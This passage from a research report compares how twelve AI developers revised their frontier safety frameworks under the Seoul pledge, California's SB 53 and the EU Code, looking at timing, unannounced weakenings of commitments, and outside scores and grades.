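| Meta will give authorities summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, as appropriate | SB 53's reports to the Office of Emergency Services |
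| Meta will publish a justification when it modifies the framework | SB 53's rule on material modifications |
| Employees will be able to report dangers anonymously and receive updates on their reports | SB 53's internal reporting channel |
| Meta will update the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the framework's adequacy or its own adherence | The EU Code's framework assessment |
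| Meta will consider whether the framework is adequate now and for the next twelve months | The same assessment in the EU Code |

One or two of these similarities could be coincidence, since most developers would plausibly choose a yearly review, but together they are too specific to be coincidental. The last two are especially notable because Meta has not signed the Code, though using the Code's language would make it easier for Meta to show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act.

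Meta added loss of control as a main risk, but not harmful manipulation. It placed radiological and nuclear weapons among "emerging" risks that need more research, arguing that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the materials. Meta's main categories are therefore narrower than those in SB 53, which includes expert help with radiological and nuclear weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk.

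Some additions go beyond the laws. Meta promised to publish a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave, test the model against it and report the results. It also gave example figures for its safeguards. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, at least 80 percent of responses should be refusals or otherwise safe, or at least 40 percent under typical attempts to break the safeguards. SB 53 does not require companies to publish such figures, which suggests that Meta was also rebuilding its safety process for its new models.

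Meta also changed how it classifies dangerous models. Previously, a model reached the high or critical level mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. The main test is now whether it could "substantially contribute" to one, which is easier to meet. Meta explains that this means being a material factor, which is close to SB 53's wording about models that materially contribute to harm.

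However, Meta weakened the consequences for critical-risk and high-risk models. The instruction at the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The second change is smaller than it looks, because the old text already included an instruction to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate. SB 53 gave Meta no reason to make either change, since it sets no acceptable level of risk and lets the company decide the consequences.

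The release of Muse Spark best explains the date of Meta's new framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) states that the company evaluated the model under that framework, and releasing the model while the old framework was still the public one would have been awkward.

The launch and the law are related explanations, however. If Muse Spark is a frontier model under SB 53 and Meta is a large frontier developer, Meta had to publish a transparency report at release describing the steps it had taken under its framework. A launch is therefore a natural time to align the framework with SB 53. SB 53 and the EU Code very probably influenced the content of Meta's framework, and the launch determined when Meta published it.

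### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause training regardless of what its competitors did. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to monitor models during training. If a model became as capable as one that required the ASL-3 Security Standard, a stronger level of security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

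Version 3.0 makes a delay depend on Anthropic's position in the industry. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and to delay development and release as necessary. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also removed a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances if its security was inadequate.

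In the announcement, which Zhu quotes, Anthropic said it wanted "realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It said it would continue to describe the risks it believed the whole industry had to address together. It argued that one company could not address these risks alone, and that it was better to admit this before models reached the higher danger levels. This explanation is about competition, not SB 53 or the EU Code.

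The suspicion that the law contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is based on the order of events. Anthropic published its separate compliance document 67 days before version 3.0 of its standing policy, so it could drop the pause without changing the text that California can enforce.

This advantage was fairly small, because SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's only framework, as long as Anthropic published the new text and a justification. Anthropic published the text anyway, along with an account of more than 14,000 words, by Zhu's count.

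Having a separate document could have kept the old promise to pause in place for longer. In a single document, the promise would have become legally binding on 1 January 2026, so a company that already doubted whether it could keep it would have had a strong reason to remove it before then. Because the policy was voluntary, Anthropic could wait until February to remove the promise.

The promise had also begun to weaken before these laws applied. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve temporary measures that gave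 the same level of assurance.

Other companies also revised their policies to take competitors into account. In April 2025, before either SB 53 or the EU duties applied, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework let the company consider how much its model added to the risk competitors' models already posed. Competitive pressure explains all three changes, whereas a separate compliance document could explain only Anthropic's, because OpenAI did not yet have one.

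In the same month that Anthropic made its pause conditional, Microsoft explicitly updated its own framework for the new laws and retained a promise to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Legal exposure evidently does not rule out such promises, though it may discourage them.

Anthropic is still committed under the EU Code to proceed only if systemic risks are acceptable, regardless of what competitors do, although Anthropic sets the standard for acceptability. Part of what it gave up voluntarily therefore remains in the Code in a weaker form.

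The compliance document made the Responsible Scaling Policy a little easier to change, but there is no evidence that it prompted version 3.0 or that the law influenced that version.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026 and published a marked-up copy each time. Zhu traced version 3.1 in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The marked-up copies give readers more than SB 53 requires, but the practice did not begin with the law, since Anthropic had already published one for version 2.2 in May 2025. There is also no public evidence that the law prompted any of the four revisions.

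### Naver's revision and the frameworks that stayed the same

Naver, the South Korean internet company, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Framework on 7 July 2026, just over two years after the first. It is a useful comparison because the three regimes had little or no legal force over Naver. The company has not signed the EU Code, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. SB 53 and the AI Act's duties for the most capable models would apply only if Naver had a large or capable enough model, which seems unlikely, though Naver has not publicly ruled it out.

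In the 2024 version, Naver aimed to evaluate its AI systems every three months, or earlier if their performance had increased sixfold. According to the press release that Zhu quotes, Naver replaced this performance test with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact. It has dropped the quarterly goal and now assesses a system's impact before launch and evaluates it again afterwards.

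Naver relaxed its schedule a few months after Microsoft did. Microsoft attributed its change to regulation, but Naver did not cite SB 53 or the EU Code. Companies also abandon fixed intervals for other reasons, which makes it harder to attribute every slower timetable to the law.

The comparison is imperfect because South Korea's own AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, may have influenced Naver. The revision shows that a developer could rewrite its framework without pressure from the EU, California or New York, but it does not show what a company would do with no AI law at all.

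As of September 2026, five of the twelve developers had not issued a second version of their frameworks. Those of G42, Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA dated from February 2025, and Magic's dated from July 2024. Zhu took the G42 and Magic texts from the Internet Archive, so they may no longer be on the companies' own websites.

A company that has not changed its framework has not necessarily broken any of these laws, since SB 53 and the EU Code both allow a company to review its framework without changing it. G42, NVIDIA and Magic have not signed the Code in any case.

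Amazon is the most informative case of the five because it has signed the Code and may also fall under SB 53. It may believe that its policy, which dates from almost eight months before SB 53 was signed, already satisfies the law. It may instead have a separate compliance document, or no model above the threshold. Public sources do not show which of these is true, but they show that the legal dates did not lead every major company to revise its standing policy.

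### Verdict on each revision

| Date | Revision | Possible legal influence | Other explanation | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Harmful manipulation; "high-impact capabilities" | Regular revisions; its own research on manipulation | Probably shaped by the EU Code |
| February 2026 | Microsoft, second version | Three laws named in the changelog; scope, new risks and review schedule aligned with them | First anniversary of the framework | Shaped by the EU Code and the state laws |
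| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Separate compliance document published 67 days earlier | Competition; earlier weakening of the pause | Not shown |
| 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.1 to 3.4 | None identified | Continued work on version 3.0 | Not shown |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta, version 2 | SB 53's threshold and reporting duties; the EU Code's review terms | Launch of Muse Spark | Very probably shaped by SB 53 and the EU Code |
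| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | List of changes inside the document | Regular revisions; a similar list in March 2025 | Not shown |
| 7 July 2026 | Naver, version 2.0 | None identified from the EU or the US states | New assessment method; possibly South Korean law | Not shown |

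## How legal deadlines and the summit pledge compare on timing

The voluntary Seoul pledge gave companies 265 days to publish a framework, from its announcement on 21 May 2024 to the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. California's SB 53 gave them 94 days, just over a third as long, from its signature to the date it took effect.

Companies could have started preparing for SB 53 before Newsom signed it, though. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* dates the start of deliberations to 7 January 2025, 359 days before the law took effect, and the bill's adoption to 13 September, 110 days before. But a company that started in January would have been preparing for a different bill. By 5 September, 118 days before the law took effect, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold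 for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and replaced "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 (2025).

The notice periods for the EU and New York vary even more, depending on which dates one counts from and to.

| Regime | Counted from | Counted to | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
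| Seoul Commitments | Announcement, 21 May 2024 | Paris summit opens, 10 February 2025 | 265 |
| EU Code | Final text, 10 July 2025 | Duties begin, 2 August 2025 | 23 |
| EU Code | Final text, 10 July 2025 | Commission can enforce, 2 August 2026 | 388 |
| SB 53 | Signature, 29 September 2025 | Act takes effect, 1 January 2026 | 94 |
| RAISE Act | Signature, 19 December 2025 | Act takes effect, 1 January 2027 | 378 |
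| RAISE Act | Signature of the replacement text, 27 March 2026 | Act takes effect, 1 January 2027 | 280 |

Providers had more than 23 days to prepare for the Code because they could read earlier drafts. MLex's *AI model providers see final draft of EU AI Act’s code* (2025) reported that the Code was published on 10 July, but the drafters had already released versions in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the entry on the Code in Kris Yotam's wiki.

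### The delay for each developer

Naver published its first framework on 17 June 2024, 238 days before the pledge's deadline, the Paris summit on 10 February 2025.

OpenAI published its compliance document on 28 May 2026, 147 days after SB 53 took effect on 1 January.

The table does the same for all twelve developers, using Zhu's dates with the corrections for G42 and Cohere given earlier. For the two laws, it counts the first new version or compliance document that each developer published after the law's text was final. It leaves out files that a developer replaced without a new version label.

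| Developer | First framework, relative to the Paris summit | First new document after the final EU Code, relative to 2 August 2025 | First new document after SB 53's signature, relative to 1 January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 510 days before | 139 days after | 13 days before |
| OpenAI | 420 before | 299 after | 147 after |
| Google DeepMind | 269 before | 51 after | 106 after |
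| Naver | 238 before | 339 after | 187 after |
| Magic | 223 before | None | None |
| Meta | 7 before | 248 after | 96 after |
| G42 | 4 before | None | None |
| Microsoft | 2 before | 183 to 210 after | 31 to 58 after |
| Amazon | 1 before | None | None |
| xAI | Same day | 18 after | 2 before |
| Cohere | 1 after | None | None |
| NVIDIA | 7 after | None | None |

The numbers in the last two columns measure the time between two dates and do not mean that a developer was late. Google DeepMind, for example, already had a public framework when SB 53 took effect, and five of the twelve developers have not signed the EU Code.

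Meta's entry uses the February date for version 1.1, which is better supported than the 14 July 2025 date in Future of Life Institute (2025). The July date would make Meta 154 days late for the Paris summit instead of seven days early, but the summit cluster would still contain six other developers.

### Bunching around the summit

Nine of the twelve developers published their first framework in the 273 days between the Seoul announcement and 17 February 2025. Seven of those nine published in the last 15 days, from 3 to 17 February. If the nine had picked their dates at random, an average of about 0.5 would have published in those 15 days.

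The pattern around SB 53 is weaker. Between its signature and the end of July 2026, the twelve developers published 16 new versions or compliance documents, two of them in the two weeks before the Act took effect. If the 16 documents were scattered at random over those ten months, any given two-week period would contain two or more about one time in six. The dates alone are therefore poor evidence that the law had any effect. The evidence that it prompted Anthropic's and xAI's December documents comes mainly from what the companies wrote in them.

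No new framework version came out in the two weeks before the EU duties began in August 2025. The only one in the two weeks before enforcement began a year later was Anthropic's update of 24 July.

Companies that were clearly working towards a date, however, used most of the time available, whether the date came from a pledge or a law. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI used between 258 and 265 of the 265 days before the Paris summit. Anthropic used 81 of California's 94 days and xAI used 92. Naver was the main exception, publishing 27 days after the Seoul announcement. NVIDIA was under unusual pressure because the British government added it to the list of signatories only three days before the summit.

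The later documents are harder to connect with a particular deadline, because several legal dates are a few months apart and almost any document is near one of them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near". That description fits the first documents from Anthropic and xAI. The 2026 documents from Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came out 96 to 147 days after California's deadline and 66 to 117 days before the Commission could enforce the EU rules.

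### Looking for a first framework outside the twelve

None of the twelve developers first published a framework under a law, but this is partly because of how Zhu chose the sample. It includes only developers that had published a framework, so it omits any that never did, and a list drawn up earlier would also omit a company that had waited for SB 53. The important test is whether any other company published its first framework after August 2025.

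METR's list from December 2025 has the same twelve publishers as Zhu's. *AI Safety Index* examined nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five had frameworks, all of them among Zhu's twelve. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (which signed the Seoul Commitments as Zhipu AI) had published none. The Index also recommended that Mistral publish a full framework.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a title that refers to a framework not in Zhu's collection, so it is a possible lead. The report assesses risks such as cyberattacks, strategic deception and self-replication. It does not count as a first framework for this comparison because it is a risk assessment rather than a developer's promises about its own models.

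The search therefore supports the finding but does not prove it, because a smaller developer could have published unnoticed and the Index stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

The delay table excludes signatories that failed to publish, so it omits the longest delays. By 3 June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai were 478 days past the Paris deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, failed to honour the commitment to publish. Averaging the delays of only the twelve that published would make the signatories look far more punctual than they were.

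### Why the laws produced no first frameworks

The simplest explanation is that the pledge came first, so few companies covered by the laws still lacked a framework. The developers most likely to pass California's thresholds for revenue and computing power had one by February 2025. This is partly why SB 53 passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares several state bills and finds that the strictest failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The higher revenue threshold probably mattered too. A $100 million threshold could have covered smaller companies, which were the least likely to have published a framework.

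If this is right, the order of events makes it impossible to compare the strength of the two instruments. If California's law had come into force in 2024, it might itself have produced the February cluster. But the explanation does not account for why Anthropic later wrote a separate compliance document before the deadline, OpenAI wrote one almost five months after it, and Amazon, which called its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* "a living document", published no new version.

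Companies may also have written frameworks for the EU that they have not published, like the separate EU text that OpenAI mentions in its compliance document.

Unseen filings cannot explain the results in California, where the law requires publication. In the EU, they make the law's effect very hard to disprove, because the lack of a public document is not evidence that a company failed to file.

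A third possibility is that companies published early because they expected legislation. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. By the time of the Paris summit, the EU had released two drafts of its Code and SB 53 had been under deliberation for 34 days. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) also notes that companies said in their 2023 commitments that they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

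On this view, the dates make the pledge look more influential than it was, because companies were also responding to laws that did not yet exist. Expected legislation could well have made companies more willing to sign in Seoul and more careful about what they wrote, but it explains the dates much less well. No law required a frontier safety framework by February 2025, yet five developers published one in the eight days up to the opening of the summit. G42 and Cohere also cited Seoul when they published. And the explanation is too easy to apply, since anyone can say that a document published before a law anticipated it.

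A fixed public date may matter more than a penalty. Everyone knew when the Paris summit would open, governments and journalists would be there, and companies could see their rivals publishing in the days before. The EU's duties had legal force from August 2025, but each signatory's filing deadline depended on its models, and no public event showed who had missed one. Seven developers published around the summit, while none published in the fortnight before the EU's duties took effect.

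Eight signatories ignored the summit's public date, so publicity evidently worked only on companies that cared about their reputation with the pledge's audience. SB 53's date was just as fixed and public, but the law also carried a penalty, and most of the companies it affected already had a framework. Separating the effect of the date from that of the penalty would require similar companies in the same position facing one without the other, which these regimes do not provide.

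The explanations are compatible, and the first and last together fit the dates best. The pledge gave companies without a framework a public occasion to produce one, and the laws then mostly applied to companies that had already done so. Expected legislation probably helped too, but publication dates can't show how much.

### One date against recurring ones

The Seoul pledge set a single date for companies to publish their frameworks. Companies promised to explain later changes publicly, but they had no schedule for reviewing the frameworks. SB 53 and the EU Code set deadlines that continue for as long as a developer builds covered models. Both require a review every year. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a modified framework within 30 days of a material change, and the EU Code requires them to give the AI Office access to an update within five business days of confirming it.

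The shorter periods can start often. Anthropic, for example, issued four versions of its compliance framework in 217 days. If it confirmed the last version on the day of publication, Friday 24 July 2026, it had to give the AI Office access by Friday 31 July. If the change was material, California required Anthropic to publish the text and a justification by 23 August, which it had already done.

Each company's deadline runs from when it changes its own framework, so publication dates could be scattered across the year even if every company complied. Checking whether those dates cluster is therefore a poor test of these legal duties, though it is a good test of a summit pledge. The frequency of revisions is a better measure, although a yearly review does not have to result in a revision.

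By Zhu's dates, the twelve developers issued eight new versions of their standing policies in 2025 and ten in the first seven months of 2026, a rise from 0.7 to 1.4 a month. But five of those ten were versions 3.0 to 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and there is no evidence that the law prompted any of them. Without Anthropic, the rate rose from 0.5 to 0.7 a month, and one of the five remaining revisions in 2026 came from Naver, which the laws probably did not cover.

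### What twelve developers can show

The frameworks published in February 2025 show that some companies will publish without the threat of a legal penalty. Other signatories of the summit pledge published nothing, so a public pledge is not enough for every company. The compliance documents from Anthropic and xAI show that a law can lead a company to publish a new document before the deadline, even if it already has a framework.

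Evidence from twelve developers is too limited to show that a pledge generally works better than a law. There was only one summit deadline and one Californian start date, so other events around either date could explain when companies published. The cases are also not independent, because companies follow what their rivals publish and Anthropic alone accounts for nine of the 16 documents published after SB 53 was signed.

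The dates also show only when companies published their frameworks, not how far they had implemented them. In its review of progress on the Seoul Commitments, Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey response, and OpenAI's implementation as still in progress. It was unclear how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs. A company that publishes on the last day with its procedures already working has arguably done more than one that publishes six months early and then starts to build them.

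A more informative test would compare developers covered by a law with similar developers that are not, over the same months. If both groups revise their frameworks more often after the law takes effect, something else, such as more capable models, is probably driving the change. If only the covered group does, the law becomes a much better explanation.

A rough comparison of the twelve companies assumes that SB 53 covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI, but not Naver, Cohere, G42 or Magic. The table shows how many companies in each group revised a framework or published a compliance document.

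| Group | Ten months before SB 53's signature | From the signature to the end of July 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed covered | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | Up 25 percentage points |
| Assumed not covered | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Up 25 percentage points |

The two groups rose by the same amount, but this is weak evidence that the law had no effect on how many developers published something new, because a change to one or two developers would alter the result. If Naver had issued its revision four weeks later, the revision would have fallen outside the period, and the law would appear to account for the whole 25 points. Leaving out Amazon and NVIDIA, which SB 53 may not cover, would make the covered group's rise 33 points. Most of these developers had also only just published their first framework in the earlier period, so they had little reason to revise it yet.

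A proper study would start with a list of companies the law covers, whether or not they have published anything, and add a larger group just below the revenue or computing threshold. New York's list of registered developers should supply part of the first group from 2027. For the EU, researchers would need the dates on which the AI Office received each framework, even if the texts stayed confidential.

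On 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act takes effect, the first yearly reviews under SB 53 come due for companies covered from the beginning, and the Illinois law begins to apply. If several developers publish new versions of their frameworks in December 2026, the timing will be weak evidence of the RAISE Act's effect, because any of the three laws could have prompted them.

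## What legal duty changed in the texts

After SB 53 took effect, developers added many new commitments to their frameworks but loosened most of the existing ones they changed. Readers usually could not tell from a developer's own account which commitments had changed and whether they had become stricter or looser. Both the loosening and the unclear accounts began before the law applied, and there is no good evidence that the law caused or fixed either.

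Most of what is known about this comes from Zhu, who measured how much of each revision a reader could learn about from the developer's own changelog, announcement or marked-up text.

### How Zhu measured silent changes

Zhu compared the commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. A commitment is any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". The study covers 710 commitments, including those that appear only in the newer version of a pair.

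For each older commitment, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer text and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not.

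Zhu then checked each material change against the revision account and put it in one of three groups:

- **Announced:** a reader of the account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- **Partly announced:** the reader would know which commitment or group of commitments had changed, but not how.
- **Silent:** the reader would not learn of the change at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the account. It has a strict and a lenient form:

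Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft announced 3 of the 21 material changes in its February 2026 revision, partly announced 5 and did not announce 13. The slower review schedule was one of the five it partly announced. The share of unannounced changes is 86 percent (18 of 21) if partly announced changes are included, which is the strict rate, and 62 percent (13 of 21) if they are not, which is the lenient rate.

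### Most changes were hard to find

Eight of the twelve pairs came with a revision account. The other four, all from xAI, did not.

| New version | Published | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, second version | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
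| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Microsoft, second version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Meta, second version | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The table leaves out xAI because a company that publishes no account has no silent revision rate under Zhu's definition. Leaving it out makes the industry look better, since the overall strict rate would be 71 percent if all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent.

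The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, 49 percent of the changed sections had no clearly announced change, compared with 64 percent for individual commitments.

Some of the unannounced changes were important. Anthropic's October 2024 changelog did not identify that the company had weakened its original promise to pause. OpenAI's list of twelve changes in April 2025 left out a new footnote, under which a model made by fine-tuning or compressing another model will ordinarily need no additional safeguards if the original is below OpenAI's "High" threshold.

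Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, but it left out or only partly announced 58 of the 86 changes. The number of separate items in an account mattered more than its length, although eight pairs are too few to be sure.

Zhu examined version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found that only the marked-up copy showed all five material changes. Someone who read only the changelog and version history could not have identified two of them. Even the marked-up copy did not state the direction of those two changes, so readers had to work it out.

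### Old commitments weakened while new ones appeared

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across the twelve pairs. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document.

When Zhu's counts for each pair are added up, about 43 percent of the older commitments had no material change, another 43 percent became weaker or no longer appeared in the framework, and 14 percent became stronger. Weakened or missing commitments were therefore about three-quarters of those that changed, not of all commitments.

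The 75 percent figure also excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 framework. When these are included, weakenings make up 48 percent of all material changes. Both percentages give every commitment equal weight, although adding a promise to publish a summary does not make up for dropping a promise to pause.

Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the rates were close, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies therefore mentioned the areas they had weakened about as often as those they had strengthened, but they were less likely to make clear that a change was a weakening.

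Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit weakenings more often than other changes. The people who write a changelog may record only the changes they had in mind, which would explain omissions but not obviously why more of them are weakenings. Or an organisation may describe what it has added more readily than what it has given up. The second explanation fits the figures better, but Zhu does not claim that any company hid a change deliberately.

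### Before and after SB 53

Three of the eight accounts were published before SB 53 took effect and five after. The strict rate was 60 percent for the earlier accounts and 67 percent for the later ones.

This does not show that the law made companies less open. Zhu makes no causal claim from so few pairs, and there are several reasons not to:

- The two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and they moved in opposite directions. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48.
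- The gap is small. If every change were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17 percent of the time. The changes are not independent, because a single account covers all the changes in a pair, so chance is an even better explanation than that figure suggests.
- The later group includes Naver, which SB 53 probably does not cover.
- Counting xAI's changes as silent would shrink the gap to three points, with 69 percent before and 72 percent after.

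The figures are evidence against the hope that SB 53 would quickly make revisions easy to follow. But the Act requires a company only to justify a material modification, so there was little reason to expect longer lists of changes.

The direction of change is no clearer. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell slightly, from 78 percent before the Act to 72 percent after. Including new commitments makes the fall look much larger, from 57 to 41 percent, but most of that fall is due to Meta. Without Meta, the later figure would be 52 percent.

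### How far to trust the coding

A language model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. Claude models also carried out the later checks. No other person coded the texts independently, and Zhu both designed the rules and settled the disputes.

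The models agreed well on whether a change was material and whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's final codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

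Most of the disagreement was over whether changes were announced or partly announced. The lenient rate was even more sensitive to whether changes were classed as partly announced or silent. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The finding that readers could not properly identify most of the changes is therefore fairly safe, but the number of changes the companies never mentioned is much less certain.

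Anthropic makes the models and also wrote two of the eight revisions that have an account. There is no sign that this biased the results, but using human coders would remove the doubt. Zhu has released the texts and codes so others can check them.

### Justifying a change and listing it

Zhu argues that the laws are wrong to require a justification for changes to a framework instead of a list of them, because a justification can leave changes out. A company could write several pages about new evidence on biological risk without mentioning that it had also dropped a promise about outside testing. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

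The argument works well against SB 53, which gives readers no right to the old text or to a list of differences.

It works less well against the EU Code, which requires a changelog to cover how the framework changed as well as why. Zhu thinks a general line would satisfy this. Microsoft's entry on its review schedule probably meets the rule as written, because it gives the change and the reason, though not the direction of the change.

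The 13 changes that Microsoft did not mention seem harder to defend, because a company that leaves out most of the material changes has arguably not described how it updated its framework. The EU rule therefore probably permits most partly announced changes but gives the AI Office grounds to object to unannounced ones. However, the rule does not explicitly require a company to list each change, and a company could argue that it had described the important ones.

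The AI Office also needs the list less than the public does, since it can compare the full texts itself. Zhu studied public accounts, and a signatory may have given the AI Office a much more detailed changelog, so a high silent revision rate is not evidence of a breach.

If companies had to list their changes, each company would decide which changes were material and could hide an important one among 85 others. Software can produce a marked-up copy without the company making that judgment, but the copy gives a corrected comma the same prominence as a deleted threshold. The best rule would probably require both a list and a marked-up copy.

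### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Zhu measured how the frameworks changed but not how good they were to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of the same twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The researchers used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results.

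| Developer | Overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which the researchers disclose.

A company that copied the group's best practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. Low scores are therefore partly a choice, since another developer had already written something better. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

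The researchers did not score compliance with SB 53 or the EU Code, so a score of 34 percent does not mean that a framework fails a legal test. They note that it "remains legally unclear" what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. They also suggest that later work could match their criteria to the Code.

Some of the low scores matter more legally than others. All twelve developers scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. A vague standard might pass under SB 53 but could be a problem under the EU Code, which has measurable tiers.

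The researchers conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies develop their own practices than at helping outsiders hold companies accountable. The new laws rely on the frameworks for this outside accountability.

### Grades after the laws applied

The SaferAI scores cover texts from 2025 or earlier. The researchers knew of Anthropic's compliance framework but scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead, because they considered the policy more comprehensive.

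The Future of Life Institute's later grades give a rough idea of what happened next. Its panel of outside experts grades companies on several subjects, including their safety frameworks, using indicators that SaferAI developed. The institute published the first set of grades below in December 2025 and the second, based on evidence up to 3 June, in July 2026.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
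| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

Two grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. xAI published a framework specifically for SB 53 between the two editions, but its grade still fell. Anthropic's grade rose even though it had made its promise to pause conditional, a retreat that one reviewer wrote had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

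The grades cannot isolate the effect of the laws, because the panel gave one grade for everything it considered under this heading and did not grade the compliance documents separately. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework, yet each received a D-, only one step below xAI. The reviewers received a summary of the relevant laws as background, but they did not grade legal compliance.

The EU Code requires signatories to assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body. When the Future of Life Institute compared five frameworks from 2025 with the Code, it found no such body in xAI's framework. In the July 2026 edition, reviewers still found that xAI lacked any "advisory, audit, or oversight body". xAI may have one that it had not described publicly after ten months of EU duties.

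### Whether legal duties make promises thinner

The main worry about making frameworks binding is that companies will promise less to avoid penalties. Others can then copy the weaker wording, and the legal minimum becomes the norm.

Microsoft's slower reviews and the vaguer wording on security audits in Anthropic's compliance document are some evidence for this. SaferAI's view that Anthropic's voluntary policy was more comprehensive than its compliance document also supports it.

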